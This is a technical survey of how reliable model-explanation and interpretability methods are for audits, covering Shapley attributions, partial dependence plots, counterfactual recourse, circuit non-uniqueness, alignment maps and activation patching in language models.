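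The argument for breaking the link holds only if the cause of interest is the value in the field. An applicant who asks what taking the course did for them needs a causal graph. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes attributions that count an input's total effect on the prediction, including its effect through other inputs. These attributions can differ between causal graphs even when the model and the records are the same. If the course leads to the certificate, each gets 0.25. If certificate holders instead got the course as a free extra, the certificate gets 0.5 and the course gets 0.

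Breaking the link also creates a practical problem, because it requires the model's output for someone who took the course but has no certificate, and no such person exists. A developer could build a model that behaves well on impossible combinations and discriminates on real ones. Popoola and Sheppard cite research showing that developers can hide discrimination from SHAP and a similar tool, LIME.

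### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

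SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the case.

The problem arises even when a model has only one input. In this example, an applicant has an income of 30, the baseline is two applicants with incomes of 20 and 40, and the scores of two possible models follow straight lines between the values shown.

| Income (thousands) | 20 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 40 |
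|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under model A | 45 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| Score under model B | 55 | 54 | 52 | 50 | 45 |

Both models give the applicant a score of 52, and both have an average score of 50 across the baseline, so any attribution method that satisfies completeness must assign +2 to income in both. Yet a small raise would increase the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B.

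The theorem has two main conditions. First, the baseline must include input values outside the range in question, as 20 and 40 are here. Second, the class of possible models must include models that combine any behaviour of interest near the case with freely chosen straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition.

An auditor may want to use the attribution alone to tell apart two behaviours near the case, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". By the theorem, for any such pair and any rule for telling them apart, the guaranteed rates of correctly recognising each behaviour add up to at most 100%. A coin toss reaches the same total, with 50% for each. The same limit applies to telling whether the model responds to an input at all. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that interpreted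 Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. That inference is not valid without further assumptions.

These guarantees have to hold for every model in the class, so a few awkward models could be responsible for the result. To see how the methods do on the kind of networks people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested, among other things, whether each method could tell if raising or lowering an input would give a higher output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

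The results for tables are more relevant to an audit of loans or hiring than the results for images, where the inputs were individual pixels. Few people want to know the effect of changing a single pixel's brightness. The networks for tables were small, so the experiments don't establish how SHAP would perform on a large commercial scoring model. But they give no reason to trust it by default.

An auditor also shouldn't be reassured when two such methods agree, because both could easily be wrong in the same way. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions.

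The auditor can avoid the problem by choosing a specific question and querying the model to answer it. Submitting incomes of 30 and 32 distinguishes model A from model B. Bilodeau and colleagues also give a guarantee for a harder task, detecting whether any change to an input within a given range affects the output. The auditor tries random values in that range and assumes a limit on how fast the output can change. Because of this limit, a model that responds noticeably at one value must also respond at nearby values, so random values are more likely to detect the effect.

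For example, an auditor might assume that the output never changes by more than the input does, and look for an output change of 1% when an input moves by up to 5%. According to their formula, each random query has a 40% chance of detecting such an effect, so five queries detect it more than 90% of the time. For ten inputs that may vary together, they estimate roughly 20,000 queries, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Two queries can refute the auditor's assumption if the output changes by more than the input between them, but no finite number of queries can prove it.

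### Partial dependence plots in fairness audits

Auditors often summarise a model's outputs in a partial dependence plot. They set one input to the same value for everyone in a dataset, average the model's outputs, and repeat this for other values. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) proves that such a plot shows the input's natural direct effect, which leaves out anything the input does by changing other inputs.

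What the plot leaves out can reverse the conclusion. Their example involves parental income P, school funding F and a graduate's starting salary S, all in arbitrary units:

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

Suppose a model has learned the salary equation exactly, so it predicts F − P². Raising P from 0 to 1 while holding funding fixed lowers the prediction by 1, and a partial dependence plot shows this drop. But in this world, having richer parents also raises school funding. The same change in P raises funding by 2, so the prediction rises by 1 overall.

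Loftus and colleagues propose plots that use an explicit causal model of the inputs to work out how the other inputs would respond when one changes. When the right causal model is uncertain, they plot the range of results from several candidates. Here, the total effect of parental income on the prediction is either +1 or −1, depending on whether parental income affects school funding. An auditor who doesn't know which is true can't say whether higher parental income raises or lowers the prediction, even with the exact prediction formula.

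Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, describe several ways these plots can miss discrimination. In their simulation of hiring, age and gender affect work experience, and experience affects the chance of an interview. That chance also rises with age for one gender and falls with age for the other, so a plot for age that averages over both genders could look nearly flat. If the model's only input is experience, gender can't be plotted, even though it has affected everyone's experience.

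The applicants in the simulation are also unrepresentative of job seekers, because 63% of one gender apply and 23% of the other. A model trained on applicants therefore gives a different plot from one trained on all job seekers. Plotting each gender separately would solve the averaging problem, but no query to the model can supply data on people who never applied.

Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, mention a 2019 dispute over the Apple Card, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an explicit input. An attribution method that scores only the model's inputs would give no score for gender. To measure the disparity, an auditor would need customers' genders from another source.

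Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanation methods applied to a finished model cannot certify that the model applies the same reasoning to every group, because that is a question about interventions. Their claim seems too strong when the model has a group field that the auditor can change, since changing it produces experimental data on the field's effect. But the claim is right about the effects of belonging to a group on a person's education and career.

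### Checking explanations that the company supplies

Companies may also explain their own decisions, and they have an incentive to make those explanations look good. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many cases an outsider must examine to check such explanations.

In one framework, a local explanation consists of a region around an applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model inside that region. For example, a bank might say that it refuses applicants with incomes below 32 and debts above 12. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation for each, and has to estimate how often the explanations are unacceptably inaccurate.

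The auditor can test a rule only on other applicants who fall inside its region. A sample of 10,000 applicants will contain about 100 of them if the region covers 1% of applicants, but probably none if it covers one in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With too few cases, any method the auditor uses will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some models and explanations.

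Regions can become tiny when a model has many inputs. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives points on the middle sphere a different answer from points on the other two. A linear rule for a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the population. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with ten inputs and less than one in a billion with twenty.

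They conclude that groups of users who pool their decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy. This applies mainly to complicated models with many inputs, since they accept that some explanations of small tables of data can be checked. Their definition also leaves out Shapley-based methods, which don't specify a region or a rule.

The biggest restriction is that the auditor cannot choose the cases. An auditor with query access could generate applicants inside the region. About 385 would be enough to estimate one rule's error rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, however small the region. But the generated applicants would have to resemble the real people in that region, and if it is very small, there may be little data about them. A rule that passes may still mislead in other ways, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat this kind of check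 as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

### From explanation to advice

A counterfactual explanation tells somebody what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The model grants a loan if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

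The applicant's total is $200,000. The model would have approved the applicant with a salary of $100,000 and the same balance, or with a balance of $30,000 and the same salary. Anybody who can query the model can check both statements.

Whether "Raise your salary and you will get the loan" is true also depends on how a higher salary affects the applicant's savings. People may save 30% of any raise, or a raise may have no effect on savings, and higher earners may have larger balances only because they tend to come from wealthier families. As with income and debt in the bank's earlier records, the same data could fit either explanation.

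| Action | Total if salary affects savings | Total if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise salary by $10,000 | $225,000, approved | $210,000, refused |
| Raise salary by $25,000 | $262,500, approved | $225,000, approved |
| Raise balance by $5,000 | $225,000, approved | $225,000, approved |

Suppose the applicant could get a job paying $10,000 more, would find it hard to save another $5,000, and has no prospect of a $25,000 raise. If salary affects savings, the best advice is to take the new job, because the higher salary would also add $3,000 to savings, which makes up the rest of the total. Otherwise, the new job won't be enough and the applicant should concentrate on saving. An auditor cannot tell which advice is right by querying the model.

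Following a counterfactual explanation can also fail completely. If taking a $100,000 job meant moving to another city and spending $5,000 of savings, the applicant's total would still be $200,000. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the variables listed in such an explanation is guaranteed to work in general only if those variables have no effect on the model's other inputs. This is a strong assumption for a variable like salary, which affects much of a person's financial life.

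Knowing the right causal graph is not enough to give reliable advice. If the applicant saved only 20% of the raise, the new job would bring the total to $220,000 and the bank would refuse again. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) notes that nobody knows the full causal model in practice, so researchers infer one under further assumptions and look for actions that are likely to succeed. A bank could state its own assumptions by telling the applicant that a $10,000 raise will be enough if they save at least $3,000 of it and nothing else on the form changes.

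## Small networks in which every candidate mechanism can be counted

An auditor who can intervene on a network's neurons can rule out explanations that queries from outside could not tell apart. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of such explanations rule out all but one. A commercial model has far too many candidate explanations to list, so they trained networks of a few neurons on logic functions, where a computer can check every candidate.

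Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs, A and B, differ. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. One way to compute XOR is to work out "A or B" and "A and B" separately, then output 1 if the first is true and the second is false. An explanation of the network has to specify which intermediate steps it uses and which neurons carry them out.

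### Two ways to search for a mechanism

Some researchers look for a circuit before asking what it computes. They delete everything outside the candidate circuit, run what remains, and measure the circuit error:

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree)

Méloux and colleagues call a circuit perfect if its error is zero. To interpret it, they choose a cut-off for each neuron, translate activations above the cut-off to 1 and those below it to 0, and label the neuron with a logic gate. The labels form a consistent mapping if applying each neuron's gate to its translated inputs always gives its translated activation. For example, if a neuron is labelled "and", and both neurons feeding it translate to 1, then its activation must translate to 1.

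Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. They test neurons with a form of activation patching, replacing an activation with one recorded on another input. For the algorithm above, the base input could be A = 1 and B = 0, and the source input A = B = 1. On the base input, "A and B" is 0 and the algorithm outputs 1. Replacing that 0 with 1, the value from the source input, changes the algorithm's output to 0. To test whether a neuron carries "A and B", we run the network on the base input, replace the neuron's activation with the one from the source input, and check whether the network's output also changes to 0.

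Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs of base and source inputs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. Four possible inputs give 16 pairs. A mapping from neurons to steps is perfect if every step has an IIA of 1. Méloux and colleagues count only minimal mappings, those perfect mappings that no other perfect mapping extends.

### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

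The XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. The other strategy, tried with only two algorithms, yielded 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each. Neither strategy settled which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it is implemented.

One circuit can have hundreds of interpretations, partly because the cut-off above which a neuron counts as on can be chosen in different ways. For another XOR network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. With a cut-off of −0.003, one of the circuit's neurons is on unless both inputs are 1, but with a cut-off of 0.321, it is on only when both inputs are 0. A neighbouring neuron can be read in the same two ways, and the two neurons swap roles between the two halves of the list.

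The 24 interpretations form six groups of four, and those in a group share the same cut-offs. Interpretations in the same group assign each neuron the same value on any given input, and disagree only about combinations of neuron values that no input produces. An auditor could test some of these disagreements by forcing the neurons into such a combination. The raw totals are therefore higher than the number of substantially different explanations, but six remain for this one circuit, and the network has 59 perfect circuits.

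The count of algorithms includes near-duplicates too. Of 56 logical formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings in this network. One amounts to "at least one input is 1, and not both", and another to "not (both or neither)". These are logically equivalent, and their mappings use the same neurons. Even if we merge them, the step "at least one" could be in either of two neurons.

### Wider layers and more tasks

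Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search on networks of different sizes, trained on various logic gates. The number of explanations rose steeply as the hidden layers got wider.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Circuit interpretations, median | Perfect minimal mappings, median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The medians exclude networks where the search found no explanation. Under 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

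Several of these counts are lower bounds. The size experiment covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components, to keep the search manageable. The search also excluded logic gates spread over several neurons, so even the count of 535.8 interpretations per circuit in the first network is too low. The 159 mappings are a minimum because the search covered only two algorithms. The 85 circuits, however, come from a complete enumeration.

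Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number fell as the network learned up to four gates, then did not change significantly between four and six. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because learning more tasks leaves a network with less spare capacity. A language model performs far more than six tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations for each behaviour, but it also has far more neurons.

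Other changes to training had mixed effects. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations per network from 107,000 to 285,000. It barely changed the number of mappings found by starting from an algorithm. Better training doesn't seem to eliminate multiple explanations, and even some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several.

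The largest network in the study learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST images. Its early layers had up to 784 units, but its last four had 3, 3, 3 and 1. Méloux and colleagues enumerated circuits only in these last four layers and found 3,209 valid ones. Any valid circuit in the early layers could continue into any of these, so if one exists, the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. This shows that ambiguity can remain in a network trained on real images, although the part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks.

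### Why simplicity did not settle the matter

Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler or sparser explanations was not enough to single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account of what a network does.

A circuit can be "simplest" in several senses. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes circuits that stop working if any single component is removed from circuits with the fewest components possible. In one of its examples, a three-component circuit stops working if any one component is removed, but still works if two particular components are removed together. A search that removes one component at a time would stop at three components, although one is enough.

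Even a search for the fewest components can end in a tie, as with neurons A and B in the bank's network. Choosing the smallest circuit also assumes that the network uses no more parts than it needs, which is doubtful because trained networks often contain redundant pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the permitted explanations, for instance by size, to address underspecification, and using more targeted interventions to address overdetermination.

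### From toy networks to large ones

Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from large language models, and that the problem may not carry over. But they argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at scale needs to show why. Their results prove that a perfect score on these tests does not guarantee a unique explanation. They cannot tell us how many explanations a particular behaviour of a large model has. (They leave open whether a useful explanation needs to be unique at all.)

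*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) later looked for the same ambiguity in larger systems, pre-trained language models. It made enumeration feasible by testing every subset of a single reported group of neurons. Alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is some evidence that the XOR counts are a poor predictor of how much ambiguity a given case will have.

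Even a unique circuit may not remain the same after retraining. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time), all with 100% accuracy on their task. It measured the smallest number of components whose activations could be swapped with the expected effect more than 90% of the time. Ten networks required two components, nineteen required three and one required four. If a bank retrains its model, an auditor would therefore have to test the explanation again, even if every decision stayed the same.

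### When any mapping is allowed

In the XOR study, each logical step had to correspond to particular neurons. Large networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually first apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations. They swap part of the result between two inputs and convert it back. They then run the rest of the network on the altered activations and calculate IIA as before.

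*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on the alignment map, this test can align almost any network with any algorithm for the same task. For a simplified construction, suppose the bank's network produces different activations for every possible application. We number the applications and re-code the activations for application 7 as the pair (7, 7), those for application 12 as (12, 12), and likewise for the rest. Replacing the first half of 7's code with the first half of 12's gives (12, 7). No application produces this code, so we can assign it activations that lead to whatever decision the algorithm predicts after the swap. Doing the same for every pair gives a perfect IIA, even if the network performs none of the algorithm's steps.

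The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered in a list, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, before training, the second condition almost always holds for transformers, the usual design for language models. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. The third condition can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

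An alignment map could exist but be impossible to find, so they also trained alignment maps. Their test on language models used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. They tested this algorithm on models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models.

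Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But flexible maps gave a perfect alignment for untrained models of every size with random weights, even though these models do not meet the theorem's fifth condition. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map gave near-perfect scores from the start of training onward, so it must have supplied the ability that the untrained models lacked.

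Testing on new cases can expose some of these alignments. IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. In another experiment, on a small network that compares pairs of numbers, one proposed algorithm's scores stayed around 50% even with a flexible map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was still not flexible enough. So the theorem does not guarantee that every search will succeed, and a search can fail because of the map rather than the network.

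### A limit on the mapping is an assumption about the network

Sutter and colleagues conclude that IIA is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers often make this assumption implicitly by choosing a type of alignment map.

| Permitted alignment map | What it assumes about the network |
|---|---|
| None, so swaps involve whole neurons | Each step has its own neurons |
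| Rotations | Each step has its own directions in the space of activations |
| Any reversible function | Steps may be encoded in any way at all |

The choice between rotations and flexible maps can change an auditor's conclusion about the same network. In one task, a network receives four items and must decide whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. With rotations, IIA for an algorithm that checks each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, as if the results of the two checks were no longer separately accessible there. With flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

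If we allow only rotations, we will miss steps that the network encodes in a more complicated way, and there is growing evidence that some networks do this. But a high score is not evidence for an explanation if we allow any transformation at all. The limit on which transformations are allowed is therefore an identification assumption, like the bank's assumption that nothing outside its records drives both income and debt. An auditor can rerun the analysis with a different limit only if the researchers say which one they used.

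The experiment with names provides some evidence for rotations. Their IIA rose during training roughly in step with the largest model's accuracy, and was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour the linear assumption, but that they cannot formally justify the inference. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even rotations may add something the model does not do. The researchers advise deciding case by case whether a linear limit is reasonable.

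### Linear maps can also mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that a linear limit is not enough. In its thought experiment, a language model chooses between "is" and "are" after "The man next to the counter" or "The woman next to the counter". Someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no connection to anything later in the model, so it cannot affect the output.

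To put numbers on the example, let G be the new neuron's value, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Let N be the model's position along a direction that controls the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above. Both sentences have a singular subject, so suppose N is −0.5 for each. An alignment map may use the direction halfway between G and N and swap the values along it. Putting the value from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence raises both G and N by 1, so N becomes 0.5 and the model continues with "are". According to the test, gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the only neuron that records gender is connected to nothing.

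They call the result a parasite feature and prove that linear maps can create one under fairly mild conditions. One direction must separate the two groups of inputs clearly, another must control the output, and the separation must be large enough compared with the spread within each group. Rotations can also create one under stricter conditions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot amplify activations. This restriction would block some of these constructions, but not those that use only rotations, because rotations don't amplify activations.

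A more realistic case is Llama 3.1 8B adding two-digit numbers, where one plausible hypothesis is that the model works out whether to carry a one. Earlier researchers had failed to find this step with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a slightly more flexible linear map and found a feature that appeared to control the carry. For 27 + 64, inserting the feature's value from a sum with no carry should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps had a strong effect.

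But when they removed the two-dimensional part of the activations containing this feature, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional parts left it at about 99.1%. The model could evidently add almost as well without the supposed carrying step. They note that other parts of the model might have compensated, so the result is strong evidence but not proof. The model may still carry the one elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

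This failure differs from the one that Méloux and colleagues counted, because an alignment could be a parasite feature even if it were the only one to pass the test. A unique result is only as reliable as the assumption that produced it, so an auditor also needs evidence for that assumption, such as the effect of removing the supposed mechanism.

### Results that do guarantee uniqueness

Some positive results exist, but they answer narrower questions. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) gives conditions under which a network's input-output function determines its weights, for networks whose neurons raise their inputs to a power. An earlier version claimed that a whole network has unique weights if every pair of neighbouring layers does, but the updated paper withdraws this claim because it is false. An auditor with white-box access already has the weights, and the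 XOR results show that a network with known weights can have thousands of interpretations.

A result about which ambiguities are harmless is more useful to such an auditor. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider representations in which each concept occupies a block of several coordinates. Two trained models may encode the same concept with different coordinates inside its block. The paper proves that any reversible re-coding within blocks preserves every causal explanation built on those blocks, as long as interventions set whole blocks and we track which block holds which concept. Moving coordinates to new positions is also harmless if we track where each one went. Any other re-coding breaks at least one such explanation.

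Their example of a harmful re-coding again uses XOR. Suppose one model stores two concepts as X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1, and another stores

Y₁ = X₁ xor X₂ and Y₂ = X₂

Both models hold the same information. But setting X₁ to 0 in the first model corresponds to copying Y₂ into Y₁ in the second, because Y₁ and Y₂ are equal whenever X₁ is 0. Setting Y₁ to a fixed value would not have the same effect, so an auditor who assumed that Y₁ stood for the first concept would make the wrong intervention.

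The theorem assumes that the learned blocks correspond to the right concepts. Zaghw and colleagues tested the transfer of interventions only in a small synthetic experiment, where edits to blocks in one model had approximately the intended effects in another. An auditor of a deployed language model would first have to establish what the blocks are, and so would again have to decide which mappings to allow.

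## Experiments on language models

Language models are too large for the exhaustive search that worked on the XOR networks. Researchers instead use a few methods that change or measure something inside the model or in the text it writes. Each method's result supports a causal explanation only under a further assumption. The table draws partly on *Position*, Lin and Liu's paper on disclosing such assumptions.

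| Method | What researchers do | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copy an internal value from one run into another | The copied value acts through pathways the model normally uses |
| Ablation | Remove a component | The rest of the model does not compensate |
| Circuit discovery | Search for a few components that reproduce a behaviour | Other inputs and settings would lead to the same components |
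| Sparse autoencoders | Rewrite activations as a few active features at a time | The model itself works with these features |
| Stated reasons | Read the reasoning the model writes before its answer | The answer depends on that reasoning as written |

### A patch that works through an unused pathway

Researchers often copy only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains this direction until the patched model gives the desired answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along such a direction can change the answer through a pathway that is otherwise inactive.

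The smallest example is a network that returns its input x. It has three hidden neurons with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is the third plus twice the second. The first neuron varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could change the output but is always 0, so only the third passes the input to the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and copy in a value from a run on 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Copying the third neuron changes the output to 5, as it should. Copying the value along the direction halfway between the first two neurons has the same effect. This raises both neurons by 2, giving hidden values of (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The copied value differs between the runs only because of the first neuron, and it changes the output only through the second. The parasite feature in the "man" and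 "woman" example arose in the same way.

They then tested GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, in which it must choose the correct one of two names. Earlier research had found components in layers 7 and 8 that signal the position of the name to avoid, and components in layers 9 to 11 that act on this signal. The MLP of layer 8, a block of 3,072 neurons, lies between these two groups and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

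Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Each patch came from a sentence with the names in the opposite order and was meant to make the model choose the wrong name. Without a patch, the right name typically leads by 3.5 in log odds, or about 33 to 1. Reducing this lead by 100% would make the two names equally likely.

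| Values copied | Average reduction in the lead | Share of answers that switch |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions cannot affect anything later in the model. The part of the learned direction in those dimensions does nothing alone, but removing it eliminates most of the effect. The three-neuron network showed the same pattern. Makelov and colleagues argue that the direction in the residual stream is faithful to the model's computation, and support this with further experiments on the mechanism, so they do not reject patching in general.

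### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the test also rejects good explanations. It applies the test to the third neuron of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that cannot affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that can, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the second part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the third neuron looks like an illusion too.

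This counterexample depends on how the vector is scaled. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than 1, so using it unscaled shrinks the copied value. Wu and colleagues note that the original code stretches such vectors to length 1. This removes the problem, although they say in a footnote that it would make matters worse. The stretched vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the two runs differ by 4/√5 along it. Moving that far raises the output from 1 to 5, so the third neuron passes.

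However, the direction between the first two neurons now also passes. The network has only one output, so the connected part of any direction that affects the output lies along the same line. The test therefore cannot separate good directions from bad ones in the small network, whichever scale we use. In GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers, a direction can pass or fail the test.

They object to the measure used for the GPT-2 result. The MLP patch switched only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and they read this as a failure to find any structure. They also point out that a patch can halve a very small lead without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving the lead matters because several components usually contribute to one signal, and three such components together would switch the answer. The lead in these sentences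 was not small, so a reduction of 46.7% is a real effect on the model's confidence, but it does not show that the patch controls the answer.

Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". Natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. A finding about that part alone therefore cannot show whether the model uses the direction.

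### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) checks the learned direction without splitting it, by comparing it with a patch that copies the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it shows what the model itself passes on from that place.

Copying part of a state can have a larger effect than copying all of it. Suppose a state has two parts, and a change of input raises each by 1. The log odds of an answer rise by 3 for every unit of the first part and fall by 2 for every unit of the second. Copying the whole state then raises the log odds by 1, while copying only the first part raises them by 3. Training that rewards a larger effect will select the first part and leave out the second, so a larger effect does not mean that the training has isolated the concept more precisely.

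Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts always add up to the effect of the whole. They tested DAS on fourteen open models, starting with the last internal state before the output. Copying that entire state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. With its usual training objective, DAS exceeded this full effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and the median for most models was about two or three times the full effect. When trained to match the full effect from the same starting directions, DAS typically came within 3% of it.

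Copying the direction learned by DAS also had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places inside six smaller models. In a film review processed by Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at one verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 9% of the full effect, while copying only the learned direction moved it by 86%. Much of this excess came from changes in how strongly the model attended to the patched word.

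The GPT-2 table has the same pattern. If the effects are additive, the rest of the MLP must push the answer the other way by about 55 percentage points. Makelov and colleagues found it implausible that the MLP really contains two parts that normally cancel, because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two communicating components. Even their successful direction had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% versus 123.6%), so the support for it has to come from the other experiments rather than from the size of its effect.

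### Planting a hidden pathway

A hidden pathway is a part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour during an intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from natural activations into harmless ones and "pernicious" ones that undermine a claim about the natural mechanism. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which patches rely on a hidden pathway.

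In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway switched on only above a threshold that no test sentence reached, so the models behaved as before. After a successful patch, the researchers switched the pathways off. If the answer changed back, the patch had worked through the wrong mechanism.

DAS often found the planted pathways. On a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", planted pathways that drove neurons outside their normal range supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model and the type of pathway. On a task with singular and plural verbs, the share of successes ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Penalising unnatural activity later in the model cut GPT-2's share on the "he" or "she" task from nearly all to under 5%.

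Standard patches on the unmodified models looked much better. Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into their normal ranges and measured how much of the effect remained. At most 0.8% of successful patches depended heavily on neurons outside those ranges, except in a Qwen2.5-7B search that could not use the most obvious directions. In that search, about 30% of successes on the verb task (49 of 154) showed this dependence, although Liu and Chen call these only candidates for a wrong mechanism.

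The low rate is reassuring only about hidden pathways that push individual neurons outside their normal range. On models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The check also covers only some neurons at the final word, so it could miss a pathway through attention. The distance between a patched activation and natural ones was no better guide. On the "he" or "she" task, the patches that worked through planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

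### Removing a component that has a backup

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a component by removing it, but other parts of the model can compensate. Suppose component A of the bank's network adds 10 points to an applicant's score, and a later component B adds 8 points only when A's contribution is missing. Removing A lowers the score by 2 points, and removing B alone changes nothing. An auditor who tests one component at a time might conclude that neither matters much, although removing both lowers the score by 10 points.

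In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found this kind of backup in large language models. As Makelov and colleagues describe it, later components that are normally dormant become active after an ablation, so the ablated component can seem unimportant when it is not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this "hydra effect" as a case of overdetermination.

Whether 2 points is the right answer depends on the estimand. It is right for an engineer who wants to know how much deleting A would change the score. To measure A's contribution when the network runs normally, the auditor can remove A while holding B at its value from the normal run. The score then falls by 10 points. This is a path-specific effect because it excludes any effect A has through B.

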